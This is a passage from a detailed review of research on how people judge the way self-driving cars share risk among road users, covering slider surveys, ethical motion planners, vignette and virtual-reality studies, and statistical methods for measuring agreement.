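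When a cyclist replaced a car carrying one person, participants gave the cyclist slightly more room. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.088). It also couldn't reflect the cyclist's greater vulnerability, because a collision killed everyone in either case.

To check whether people had understood that leaving the middle made a collision more likely, the researchers invited some participants back and asked 51 of them to put the yellow car where their own risk as a passenger would be lowest. The average answer was 49.5, the exact middle, but the standard error of 1.75 implies that individual answers typically differed from the average by about 12 steps. Some of the spread in the main study must therefore come from guesswork or careless use of the slider rather than moral disagreement.

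### Fewest collisions or fewest deaths

An invented formula, which is not the study's own, makes the choice easier to see. Suppose an empty self-driving car is driving between a car with three people and a car with one. Let x be its closeness to the car with three, from 0 (as far away as possible) to 1 (as close as possible). Its closeness to the car with one is then 1 − x. If the chance of hitting each car rises with the square of closeness, and k is a small number, then:

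total chance of a collision = k[x² + (1 − x)²]

expected deaths = k[3x² + (1 − x)²]

The total chance of a collision is lowest in the middle (x = 0.5), while expected deaths are lowest at x = 0.25. Moving the car from x = 0.5 to x = 0.25 raises the chance of a collision by 25 per cent and lowers expected deaths by 25 per cent.

This improvement more than doubles the lone driver's risk, while reducing the risk to each of the other three by three-quarters. Goodall objects that most approaches to risk management are based only on the total risk, regardless of who bears it. He suggests making the value assigned to a life rise steeply as death becomes more likely, which would make a car less likely to concentrate risk on one person. A simple way to get a similar effect is to square each person's risk before adding the risks, which makes the best position about x = 0.41.

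| What the car minimises | Position (x) | Risk to each of the three | Risk to the lone driver | Total chance of a collision | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0.50 | 0.25k | 0.25k | 0.50k | 1.00k |
| Sum of squared risks | 0.41 | 0.17k | 0.35k | 0.52k | 0.85k |
| Expected deaths | 0.25 | 0.06k | 0.56k | 0.63k | 0.75k |

On a slider with 99 steps, about 25 steps separate the top row from the bottom one. People miss their target by about 12 steps, so researchers can't reliably tell from one answer which aim a person had. They would need several answers from each person to distinguish someone who dislikes concentrated risk from someone who stopped the slider a little early.

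### Passengers who accept more risk

The German participants also moved the yellow car away from the middle when they imagined sitting in it. They accepted a higher chance of their own death to make a worse collision less likely. In the earlier surveys of crash dilemmas, by contrast, people approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers but preferred not to buy one.

One reason may be that participants had to give up so little. In the invented example, a passenger would die whichever car theirs hit, so the choice is between four deaths and two. Expected deaths are lowest at x = 0.33, where the passenger's own risk is 11 per cent above its minimum. If that minimum is one in a million, the passenger accepts about one extra chance in nine million of dying, whereas sacrificing oneself in a crash dilemma means certain death.

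Krügel reports no significant difference between the answers of participants who were in the car and those who were not. This held when the researchers compared situations with the same numbers of people in the neighbouring cars, and when they compared situations with the same total number of people who would die, including the passenger. If participants had minimised expected deaths exactly, they would have driven nearer the middle with a passenger on board, and the first comparison should have shown a difference. Either participants judged only roughly, or groups of about 100 per combination were too small to detect the difference.

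The finding that passengers accepted some extra risk is firmer, but it comes from people who risked nothing themselves. The researchers suggested repeating the study with real money, which participants would forfeit if "their" car crashed. How companies describe the risk could also matter. A buyer who would accept an extra chance in nine million on one trip might still refuse a car advertised as 11 per cent more likely to kill its owner.

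### The same pattern in eight countries

In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) extended this work to almost 11,000 people in eight culturally different countries. In every country, the vast majority weighed the probability of an accident against its severity instead of simply minimising the probability. The balance they struck hardly differed between countries. The social dilemma disappeared in all eight, and participants in every country gave cyclists no extra protection beyond what their greater vulnerability justified.

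The result for cyclists suggests that the slight preference in the German survey was either due to chance or too small to matter for policy. This doesn't count against rules that give cyclists more space. A cyclist is far more likely than a driver to be badly hurt in a collision, so a car that takes the severity of injuries into account will keep further away from cyclists.

Krügel and Uhl conclude that a worldwide consensus would be easier to reach on how to share out risk than on how to handle crashes. The contrast with the Moral Machine supports this, but the two surveys asked about different things. Some of the largest differences between the Moral Machine's groups of countries concerned age, gender and pets, while the German slider task mainly varied the number of people. Countries might look just as divided about everyday risk if the pictures showed a child on one side and an elderly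 person on the other.

Answers about the number of people can be compared more closely, because countries in the Moral Machine also differed in how strongly they favoured saving more lives. The similar answers about numbers in eight countries are therefore some evidence that people agree more when asked about risk. A firmer test would ask the same people both kinds of question.

### Whether the task creates the agreement

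People will probably agree more about everyday risk, because the stakes on any one occasion are small and nobody has to choose a victim. The answers also come in degrees, so two people who disagree can still be close. If one wants the car at x = 0.3 and the other at x = 0.4, a car at 0.35 will nearly satisfy both.

The 2022 studies cast doubt on whether small stakes make people agree more. When the lone road worker faced a 1 per cent risk and the five faced 0.2 per cent, participants divided much as they had when the lone person was certain to die. The slider probably does more to bring answers together, because it lets people compromise.

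That is an advantage when the rule concerns a distance, such as how much space to leave a cyclist. It could be misleading when a car must do one thing or the other. Two people who place the slider at 0.45 and 0.55 give almost identical answers, but they might choose opposite sides if the car had to hit somebody. People might also agree closely on the right passing distance but disagree about whether the car should pass at all.

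An average can also hide disagreement. Suppose the average position is x = 0.375 in the example with three people and one. Everyone may have chosen roughly that position, or half may have chosen 0.5, which minimises collisions, and the other half 0.25, which minimises deaths. Two countries could therefore have the same average even if people agreed in one and were divided in the other.

The finding that a vast majority in each country departed from minimising collisions is more useful here because it concerns individuals. Its strength depends on how far from the middle an answer had to be to count as a departure. The German follow-up showed that many people will land a few steps from the middle by accident.

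The German task also left out most of what people argue about on the road. Nobody in the pictures had broken a traffic rule, and the yellow car couldn't slow down. No one gained time by accepting more risk or imposing it on someone else. Goodall cites the philosopher Hansson, who distinguishes between the people exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. When a car squeezes past a cyclist, the cyclist bears most of the danger, the passenger saves time and the manufacturer has chosen the software. In the slider task, people choose who should be exposed, but nobody benefits from the risk, so their answers can't show whether they think the exchange is fair.

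In another study by Krügel and Uhl, with 1,138 people in the United States, a car had to choose between two actions that both risked a fatal accident. Some participants learned that the car would stop, call the police and record the accident after one action but not the other. This could not save anyone, because the accident was fatal either way, but this one detail substantially changed which action people chose. A survey that varies only numbers and distances may therefore find agreement that would weaken if participants knew more.

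### A planner with several principles

Engineers have built planners that share out risk in ways the surveys could help to set. The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues, for example, needs an estimate of the harm that each collision would do. The estimate runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how much a collision changes a road user's speed:

change in A's speed = mass of B ÷ (mass of A + mass of B) × speed of A relative to B

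If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kilograms with the bicycle, the cyclist undergoes 94 per cent of the change in speed and the car 6 per cent. A second formula, which the researchers fitted to American crash records, estimates harm from the change in speed and the point of impact. It has separate versions for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists.

Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate the planner's limit on risk with a car that stays behind some cyclists because overtaking would exceed it. The planner scores the risk of each path within the limit according to four principles:

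- The Bayes principle favours the lowest average risk across all road users.
- The equality principle favours small differences in risk between them.
- The maximin principle favours the path on which the worst possible injury is least severe, however unlikely it is.
- The responsibility principle gives less weight to the risk of people who created the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

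The Bayes and responsibility principles share one weight, while the equality and maximin principles each have their own. The responsibility principle also assigns a little responsibility to every motor vehicle, because its mass and speed endanger others. The planner always counts at least part of a rule-breaker's risk.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared the ethical planner with a selfish one, which considered only the car's own risk, in 2,000 simulated scenes. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group, since most risks were close to zero. These risks were similar for the self-driving car under both planners, but clearly lower for other road users under the ethical one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. In the simulated accidents, however, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much total harm under either planner, which the researchers attributed partly to the small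 number of accidents. They did not test the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo objected in 2023 that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context, and that the principles can directly oppose each other in certain situations. The principles conflict in the example of the car between three people and one, if the planner counts each person separately. The Bayes principle leads to x = 0.25, where expected deaths are lowest, while the equality principle leads to x = 0.5, where everyone's risk is the same. The maximin principle doesn't affect the choice because every collision is equally fatal, and responsibility doesn't affect it because nobody is responsible for the danger.

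Conflict between principles isn't necessarily a fault, since Geisslinger and colleagues combined several because they thought none was sufficient alone. It does make the weights decisive. If w_B is the weight of the Bayes principle and w_E that of the equality principle, the invented formula puts the best position at:

x = 0.25 + w_E / (2w_B), up to a maximum of 0.5

With equal weights, which the researchers used as an example, the car would stay in the middle. The German participants moved it away from there, so under this formula equality should have less than half the weight of average risk. If they had placed the car at x = 0.35 on average, equality would have a fifth of the weight. Geisslinger and colleagues propose user studies to find such weights, and a slider task could help.

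However, the planner's harm formula does not include the number of people in a vehicle, the feature to which the German participants responded most clearly. Cars would need to count each other's passengers or share the counts by radio before a planner could use them.

### Risk from the other driver's point of view

Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that the planner estimates everyone's risk using only the self-driving car's information. If the car overtakes a slower vehicle through that driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead, the planner has data on both vehicles and may correctly calculate a low risk. But the other driver didn't see the car coming, can't predict what it will do and may reasonably feel in danger.

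Their own planner therefore estimates the risk of a collision both from the self-driving car's position and from each other road user's position, including how uncertain that person is about the car's next move. The planner can minimise the first risk ("egoistic"), the second ("altruistic") or the average of the two ("collective"). At one simulated T-junction, the egoistic car turned left before another vehicle arrived, while the collective car stopped and let it pass.

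The collective setting produced the trade-off described earlier, raising the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowering that of each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic setting performed worst overall. Compared with the collective setting, it put the car in considerably more danger without consistently making others much safer. Sharing risk doesn't necessarily make a car drive too cautiously. In one test, a car using the collective setting merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed down and took a larger gap when they couldn't.

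The simulations covered T-junctions, merging lanes and an American motorway, but 547 of the 683 scenes were at T-junctions. The percentages may be quite different for a car overtaking a cyclist, where the difference in vulnerability is much greater.

Under the collective setting, the car takes on some risk for other people's benefit, as the German participants did. Tolksdorf and colleagues describe this as consistent with human driving behaviour and cite the slider survey as evidence. But participants in that survey moved a picture of a car with no time limit, and people may be less generous when driving.

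## Rating everyday driving stories and choosing in a simulator

Researchers can use vignettes, short stories that respondents read and rate, to include what the slider surveys left out, such as broken traffic rules and a driver's reasons for hurrying. They can also put people in a driving simulator and watch what they do. Ratings of everyday stories suggest that people react to a driver in much the same way whatever ethical theory they prefer. But two studies of nearly identical stories produced conflicting results on whether people want the driver to obey the rules. Simulator studies have given more consistent results, though nearly all of them concern crash dilemmas.

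### Character, act and outcome

According to the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which Dubljević and Racine proposed in 2014, people judge a situation by the character and intentions of the person acting (the agent), what that person does (the deed) and how it turns out (the consequence). On the road, the deed is usually obeying or breaking a traffic rule. If the model is right, people will find a situation acceptable when all three are good and unacceptable when all three are bad.

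Mixed cases are harder, such as one in *Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025) in which a drug dealer with illegal goods in the car carefully drives a bleeding child to hospital, where the child dies.

Of the three components, virtue ethicists should care most about the agent, deontologists about the deed and consequentialists about the consequence. Suppose a considerate driver illegally crosses a solid line to give a cyclist room, and nobody gets hurt. A strict deontologist should mark the driver down for crossing the line, while a virtue ethicist or a consequentialist should find little to object to. If people judge this way, those who hold different ethical theories will disagree about a rule on solid lines.

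### A school run and a trip to the vet

Pflanzer and colleagues tested the model on people with at least a master's degree in philosophy, mostly in North America, because they were likely to know which theory they preferred. Dubljević, one of the researchers, said in AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions* that the team also chose philosophers because they would be the "most detail-oriented set of critics" of the method. Of the 306 complete responses, the researchers removed 32 from people who gave the same answer to every question in a list, which left 274.

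In the first story, a caring or abusive parent is late for the school run and comes to a yellow light. The parent either stops or speeds up, and either the child gets to school on time or the car has a minor accident and the child misses school. In the second story, a man is driving his disabled mother's cat to the animal hospital. He is kind or hostile to a stray dog, obeys the traffic rules or ignores a stop sign, and delivers the cat safely or causes an accident.

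Each story had eight versions because three of its details had two options each. Each respondent read one randomly chosen version of each story and rated how acceptable the driver's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10. They gave one rating for themselves and one for society, and the researchers averaged the two.

The effect of the deed is the average rating when the driver obeyed the rule minus the average when the driver broke it, with character and outcome held equal. This was the largest of the three effects, at 2.73 points. The effect of character was about 2.1 points (calculated from the published test statistics), and that of the outcome was 1.08.

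The effects don't simply add up, as the average ratings for the school run show:

| | Speeds up at the yellow light | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive parent | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Caring parent | 4.6 | 7.8 |

Stopping raised the rating by 1.8 points for the abusive parent and by 3.2 for the caring one. Pflanzer and colleagues suggest that engineers could give each component a number from 0 to 1 and a weight. A plain weighted sum would miss the difference between the two parents, because stopping would add the same amount to every driver's rating.

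### Whether ethical theory made a difference

To find out which theory each respondent leaned towards, the researchers asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, eleven statements about what mattered to them in judging a situation, such as whether the people involved had good intentions, respected certain rules or caused happiness or suffering. A program then sorted respondents with similar answers into three groups, which the researchers labelled virtue ethics (159 people), utilitarianism (78) and deontology (37).

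The groups did not detectably differ in how much weight they gave to character, deed and outcome. Pflanzer and colleagues conclude that philosophers relied on shared intuitions instead of their theories, which points to "a potential universal core" in moral judgements about traffic. They think this makes widely accepted guidelines for self-driving cars more likely.

This study is weak evidence for the finding, but the finding would matter a great deal if it were right. Philosophers have thought about ethical theory more than most people, so if differences in theory don't lead them to disagree about a yellow light, they probably won't lead engineers and cyclists to disagree either. The finding would also fit the case of the American commissioners, who agreed on recommendations for different reasons.

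The deontology group had only 37 people, so four or five of them read each version of a story. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that stopping at the light could have raised ratings by 1.5 points more in the deontology group than in the virtue group without the difference being statistically significant. That difference would be larger than the outcome's overall effect on ratings.

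The group labels are also doubtful. The virtue group agreed more strongly with the statements about rules and duties (5.47 on average) than the deontology group did (5.15). Its members gave high marks to all three kinds of statement, so many of them may think that all three matter. The researchers also estimated separate weights for each respondent and again found no difference between the groups. But each person rated only two stories, which is too few to determine three weights.

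In the story about the cat, the three details and the respondent's theory together explained about 8 per cent of the variation in ratings, which is no better than chance, compared with 49 per cent for the school run. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with the school run alone and got the same result. The case for a universal core then depends on a single story about a parent at a traffic light.

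People within each group can also disagree even when the group averages are similar, and Pflanzer and colleagues found more variation within the groups than between them. Showing that the groups judge alike would also require an equivalence test, which checks whether any difference is too small to matter.

The drivers in the stories were all human, and respondents knew how each trip ended, whereas a self-driving car has to choose before anyone knows the outcome. Pflanzer and colleagues warn of moral luck, which here means that people may think a driver more reckless just because a risky decision happened to end badly. Suppose a car squeezes past a thousand cyclists in exactly the same way and clips one of them. People who judge by outcomes may condemn that one pass and accept the other 999. A rule has to cover all thousand passes, so whoever writes it needs to know what people think of the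 risk.

### The same stories on video

A follow-up from September 2026 had larger and more even groups. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, gave slightly adapted versions of the two stories to 457 ethicists who had submitted work to a bioethics journal. About half read the stories, and the rest watched them as computer-animated clips.

In a second study, 146 students with no formal background in moral philosophy watched clips on a 360-degree screen. They saw the same two stories and three new ones, including one about a driver who must make way for an ambulance on a narrow mountain road. Each student rated 15 clips.

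The table compares the effects, in points on the 10-point scale. The students' figures are for what they personally found acceptable.

| Component | Philosophers, text (Pflanzer and colleagues) | Ethicists, text | Ethicists, video | Students, 360-degree screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | +2.1 | +1.1 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| Obeying the rule | +2.7 | −1.4 | +1.7 | +0.9 |
| No collision | +1.1 | +2.0 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

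Ethicists who read the stories preferred drivers who broke the rule, although philosophers who read almost identical stories a year earlier had strongly preferred drivers who obeyed it. Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation. They suggest that some readers saw driving past a stop sign as breaking only a convention, or imagined circumstances that excused it.

This reversal is stronger evidence against a shared core than the small deontology group is. A regulator would conclude from the first study that people want a car to stop at a yellow light, but the ethicists who read the stories in the second study would suggest the opposite.

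The finding about theory held up better. This time the ethicists divided almost evenly into 149 deontologists, 146 virtue ethicists and 142 consequentialists, and theory again made no detectable difference. When the researchers compared two statistical models of the students' personal ratings, the data favoured by a factor of about 63 the model in which theory did not change reactions to the clips. This is positive evidence that students with different theories react similarly, which the first study lacked. The questionnaire is still a weak point because the ethicists' answers fitted the expected division into three theories rather poorly.

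Surprisingly, students classed as deontologists rated rule-breaking slightly higher than rule-following. The choice of clips may explain this. The researchers left out the versions in which everything was good or everything was bad. Among the remaining versions, two in three rule-following drivers had a bad character, compared with one in three rule-breakers. Unless the comparison corrected for this, the students may have rated rule-following lower because more of those drivers had a bad character.

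Character was the only component that had a clear effect in the same direction in every format, but the scripts probably exaggerated that effect. The clips opened with a parent mistreating a child or a man being violent towards a dog, and Cecchini and colleagues think such scenes may have led viewers to overlook a minor collision. A self-driving car has no private life to judge, but the researchers suggest that its driving style could take the place of character, because a car can seem aggressive or kind in how it accelerates, brakes and gives way at junctions. However, no one in either study rated a self-driving car.

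Ratings of human drivers may not apply unchanged to self-driving cars. Mayer's doctoral thesis from Düsseldorf, *Autonome Fahrzeuge und moralische Dilemmas* (2022), reports two experiments in which people rated actions in crash dilemmas. Participants rated the same action with the same result as more justifiable when a human driver took it than when a self-driving car did. The gap narrowed when the car had human traits.

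### Choosing at the wheel

Simulators let researchers study how people act as well as how they judge others. Virtual reality gives users a sense of being present in the scene, and driving has become one of its main uses in research on moral decisions, according to the review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (2025).

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a suburban road. Two obstacles appeared out of the fog, one in each lane, and participants chose a lane with the arrow keys. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals and people of different ages. Participants had four seconds to choose in some trials and one second in others.

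The researchers then gave each obstacle a value, v, chosen to fit everyone's decisions as closely as possible. Leaving aside small preferences for one lane or the other, the chance that a driver spares A and hits B is:

P(spare A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v_A − v_B))

When drivers had four seconds to choose, the boy had a value of 2.76 and the man 2.12, so the model predicts that they would spare the boy about 65 per cent of the time. It correctly predicted 92 per cent of choices when people had four seconds and 81 per cent when they had one.

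These figures exaggerate how far people agreed about difficult cases, because many pairs were easy, such as a person and an object. A simpler model that gave every individual human the same value predicted the slower choices almost as well (91 per cent). The researchers also excluded three people because more than half of their choices went against the model's predictions. Those three may have misunderstood the task, but a study of agreement shouldn't exclude people just because they disagree.

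Choices made in a hurry partly reflect mistakes. When one lane was empty, people with four seconds to choose hit the obstacle in the other lane 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for people with one second.

In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) tested 189 people in a similar simulator. When drivers had to hit either one adult or two, only 7 of the 189 hit the two. Drivers also mostly spared younger people rather than older ones. They still spared children when the adult was kneeling, so the children's height doesn't explain the preference.

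The researchers then put one adult on the pavement and a larger group on the road. German law forbids driving on the pavement, and rule 9 of the German ethics commission protects people who have no part in creating a risk. Most drivers steered onto the pavement anyway to save the larger group. Nearly all drivers behaved as if they would always swerve once the number of people on the road exceeded a fixed threshold. Changing 2.6 per cent of the choices would have made every driver consistent with such a threshold. Across all drivers, the best-fitting threshold lay between two and three people.

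In another test, drivers could save a group only by driving off a cliff. The best-fitting threshold then rose to between four and five people. A regulator could learn more from thresholds like these than from an average, because researchers can count how many people share a threshold. But some participants said afterwards that the car had seemed too slow to kill anybody. They had chosen to injure the group and stay alive, which wasn't the choice the researchers meant to test.

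People also tend to approve of what drivers do in simulators. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, report a strong correlation between drivers' choices in dilemmas and how acceptable observers rated them.

People's approval of a driving decision doesn't settle how engineers should program a car. Keeling (2017), commenting on the study by Sütfeld and colleagues, objected to inferring what a manufacturer should make a car do from what people choose in a simulated collision. In a *Response*, Sütfeld and colleagues (2018) described their work as a test of virtual reality as a research method and a contribution to the debate. That more modest claim is easier to defend, since the drivers who swerved onto the pavement may have been wrong to do so.

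### How answers shift between text and simulator

Some moral choices differ greatly between written stories and virtual reality. Sütfeld and colleagues describe an experiment by Francis and colleagues on a version of the trolley problem in which the only way to save five people is to push a stranger off a bridge. About 10 per cent of people who read the story approved of pushing, but in virtual reality people pushed the stranger in up to 70 per cent of trials.

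Choices in traffic dilemmas change much less. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, 85 people in one study and 93 in another made the same kinds of choices whether they read the dilemmas or saw them from a driver's view of a three-dimensional road. Across all formats, they spared children about 90 per cent of the time and elderly people about 10 per cent.

The one clear exception was in the second study, where people valued the elderly more highly when they saw them than when they read the word "elderly". The word may make age stand out, or the animated figures may have looked younger than the researchers intended. A four-second time limit made no clear difference, but limits of 1.2 to 1.6 seconds weakened the preference for the young, perhaps because people misread the scene or pressed the wrong key.

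People's judgements of crash dilemmas may change little between formats because the dilemmas contain so few facts. A child in one lane and an adult in the other are much the same in words and in pictures. A video about an abusive parent gives viewers far more to react to than a line of text does, which may be why ratings of everyday driving changed so much on video. Researchers who study everyday driving would therefore be wise to test each story in more than one format.

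### Passengers, pedestrians and observers

Stakeholders view a self-driving car's choice from different positions. A passenger is inside the car, a cyclist or pedestrian is in front of it, and a regulator watches from outside. Several experiments have randomly assigned people to these positions, so any difference between the groups' answers must come from the position rather than the kind of person in it.

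Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, showed 184 people crash dilemmas in virtual reality. Each person watched as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, saw either a human driver or a self-driving car, and chose the more acceptable of two actions. In most dilemmas, the person's role made no detectable difference to the choice. When the car could avoid pedestrians by hitting a parked van, almost everyone in every role preferred that it hit the van.

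When the alternative was a cliff, about 53 per cent of people overall preferred the car to go over the edge, but passengers were much less willing to accept this than pedestrians or observers. People in all three positions therefore seem to agree as long as the passengers have a good chance of surviving, which is usually true in everyday driving.

A second study, with 368 people online, found more agreement about self-driving cars than about human drivers. Participants imagined being in the car, being a pedestrian or observing. The car or driver could stay on course and hit one to four pedestrians, or swerve and endanger the car's one occupant. For self-driving cars, people in all three positions became clearly more willing to accept swerving once there were two pedestrians in the road. For human drivers, the shift came at three pedestrians among people who imagined being in the car and at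 four among observers. Those who imagined being pedestrians mostly wanted the driver to swerve even for one.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants a common rule for self-driving cars, though the statistical evidence for the difference is fairly weak (p = 0.029). Kallioinen and colleagues also found that people judged human drivers and self-driving cars much alike overall, while Mayer found that people judged the cars more harshly. Kallioinen and colleagues asked which action was better, whereas Mayer asked how justifiable an action was after the car had taken it. People may want a car to act as a human would and still blame it more afterwards.

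*Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) reported larger differences between positions. In the first experiment, 325 people, most of them young women, looked at simple sketches of a self-driving car that had to kill either its one passenger or one, two, five or ten pedestrians. People who imagined being the passenger were always the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who imagined being a pedestrian were the most willing. The gap narrowed as the number of pedestrians grew but remained even at ten. A repeat with people from a research panel gave the same pattern.

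Mayer and colleagues then reversed the numbers, with up to ten people in the car and one on the road. Passengers and pedestrians still differed, but everyone became less willing to sacrifice the passengers as their number rose. Across the experiments, most people accepted their own death if it would save many others, whichever position they were in. The researchers used an indirect questioning method that hides individual answers to check whether people said this only to look good, and found no sign that they did.

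Observers' answers fell between those of passengers and pedestrians. They were closer to the pedestrians' answers when the larger group was on the road. When the larger group was in the car, Mayer reports that observers in the panel sample were much closer to the passengers. Observers apparently gave more weight to the number of people in each group because their own lives were not at stake, so their position seems suitable for a regulator.

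But observers were sometimes less confident in their answers. When Kallioinen and colleagues asked people to choose between endangering children and endangering a larger group of adults, most preferred to endanger the adults. Observers who made this choice rated their confidence at 36 out of 100 on average, compared with 56 to 59 for people who imagined standing in one of the groups.

Assigning positions at random does not capture the other differences between real stakeholders. A lorry driver who imagines being a pedestrian still has years of driving experience, and an engineer who imagines being a passenger still knows how the brakes work. The experiments also concern certain or near-certain harm. In the German slider survey, where the risks were tiny, position made no detectable difference. None of these studies asked anyone to imagine being the cyclist.

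## Measuring how alike people's judgements are

To measure how far cyclists, drivers and regulators agree, researchers have to turn their answers into numbers. They can do this in several ways, and the same two people can look nearly identical by one measure and far apart by another. Researchers can also group people with similar answers, or test whether everyone's answers reflect one shared view.

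The table shows invented ratings of what a self-driving car might do when it comes up behind a cyclist. Four people rated each manoeuvre from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable). Ana and Ben cycle to work, while Chloe and Dev drive.

| What the car does | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits behind the cyclist for a minute | 8 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Crosses a solid line to leave plenty of room | 7 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
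| Briefly breaks the speed limit to get past | 6 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Passes with one metre of space | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Passes with half a metre of space | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

### Matching, correlation and distance

The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two people reach the same verdict. If a rating of 6 or more counts as approval, Ana and Chloe both approve of everything except passing with half a metre of space, so they match on every case. Ben approves only of waiting, so he matches Ana on two of the five cases.

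A correlation measures how closely two people's ratings rise and fall together. It runs from 1 (perfectly) through 0 (not at all) to −1 (in opposite directions). Ben rates every manoeuvre two points lower than Ana, so their correlation is 1, even though they usually reach different verdicts.

A distance shows how far apart the ratings are. The usual formula squares the difference on each case, adds the squares and takes the square root. For Ana and Dev:

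distance = √[(8 − 7)² + (7 − 7)² + (6 − 5)² + (6 − 5)² + (3 − 4)²] = 2

| Compared with Ana | Matching verdicts | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 40% | 1.00 | 4.5 |
| Chloe | 100% | 0.68 | 5.7 |
| Dev | 60% | 0.90 | 2.0 |

Ana is most like Chloe by verdicts, Ben by correlation and Dev by distance. The right measure depends on the decision. A regulator who has to allow or forbid a manoeuvre needs to compare verdicts. An engineer who only wants to know how people rank the manoeuvres can use correlation. Ana and Ben, for example, rank all five in the same order. Distance suits questions of degree, such as how much space to leave. It also works for averages, and *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* uses it to score its models.

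Two people can also match by luck. Ben and Dev match on four cases out of five, but Ben approves of only one manoeuvre and Dev of only two. If their approvals fell on the cases at random, they would still match 56 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6). Cohen's kappa, a common correction, gives the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.55

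Researchers use similar figures to check whether they can measure people's reasons. Two Korean studies asked drivers to explain their choices in crash dilemmas and then coded the explanations. *Human Driver's Reasoning on Moral Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* found three themes: protecting oneself and one's passengers, justice, and reasoning that changed with the situation. *자율주행 자동차의 딜레마 시나리오에서 운전자 관점의 도덕 코드* (2020), on drivers' moral codes, reports agreement of only 0.35 between its coders. When coders disagree this much about a driver's reason, they can't say with much confidence that two drivers had the same one, so agreement on principles is harder to measure than agreement on verdicts.

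### Differences within and between groups

Researchers who already have groups in mind, such as cyclists and drivers, can split the variation in ratings into two parts:

total variation = variation between groups + variation within groups

On crossing the solid line, the cyclists' average is 6, the drivers' is 8.5 and the overall average is 7.25. Each group's average is 1.25 points from the overall average, so the variation between groups is 4 × 1.25² = 6.25. The variation within groups is the sum of the squared differences between each person's score and their own group's average, which is 6.5. About half of the total variation is therefore between the groups.

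Over all five cases, the share between groups is only 29 per cent. Dividing these four people into pairs at random would give 33 per cent on average, so this result is not evidence of a real difference between cyclists and drivers. Small groups always differ somewhat by chance, and researchers have to allow for this before they treat a difference as real.

If differences between groups account for a small share of the variation in people's judgements, this may only mean that cyclists disagree with each other as much as they disagree with drivers. A regulator would then learn little from asking one representative of each group.

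### Sorting people without deciding the groups beforehand

Clustering programs group people by their answers. For k-means clustering, the researcher supplies the ratings and the number of groups, k. The program picks k starting points, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until nobody changes group. It then lists each group's members and their average ratings.

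With k = 2, the best division of the four people puts Chloe alone and the other three together, mainly because Chloe gave two ratings of 10. So neither the cyclists nor the drivers form a group.

Hierarchical clustering starts with each person separate and repeatedly joins the two closest people or groups. This produces a tree that the researcher can cut at any level, so the number of groups doesn't have to be set in advance. If closeness is measured by distance, Ana joins Dev, then Ben joins them, and Chloe comes last. If it is measured by matching verdicts, Ana joins Chloe and Ben joins Dev. A report of two "moral types" among these four people would therefore depend on which measure the researcher chose before running the program.

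Both methods return groups whether or not any exist. Suppose people's preferred passing distances are spread evenly from 1 to 2 metres. K-means with two groups will split them at 1.5 metres, producing a "cautious" group that averages 1.75 metres and a "bold" group that averages 1.25. The split will account for 75 per cent of the variation, although two people on either side of 1.5 metres may want almost the same distance.

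Adding groups always seems to improve the fit. Among the four people, the variation within groups falls from 45.75 with one group to 13.3 with two, 2 with three and 0 with four. To avoid being misled by this, researchers can run the program on artificial data that contain no groups and check whether a new sample produces the same types. The same caution applies to the three clusters of countries that Awad and colleagues found, though these clusters match known cultural patterns, which is some evidence that they are not just an accident of the method.

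### Moral types in Korea and Canada

*Human moral reasoning types in autonomous vehicle moral dilemmas* (2020) is the best-known attempt to sort people into types by their moral reasoning about self-driving cars. To compare Korea, as a highly collectivist culture, with Canada, as an individualist one, Jimin Rhim and colleagues held long interviews with 33 Koreans and 37 Canadians about crash stories they had written with more realistic detail than the usual dilemmas. They then used k-means clustering to group the participants by their reasoning, and named the three types Moral Altruist, Moral Non-determinist and Moral Deontologist.

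*A Deeper Look at Autonomous Vehicle Ethics* (Rhim, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reproduces one of the stories. The participant is driving a truck on a rural road with one lane each way when a car changes lane and comes straight at the truck. The truck can hit the car, which will kill the careless driver and slightly injure the participant. Or it can leave the road and hit a utility pole, which will seriously injure the participant and harm no one else.

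This story separates people who judge by the amount of harm from people who judge by who was at fault. A Moral Machine picture could show that someone was crossing illegally, but users couldn't explain how much that mattered to them. Interview participants could explain their choices, so the types describe people's reasons as well as their judgements.

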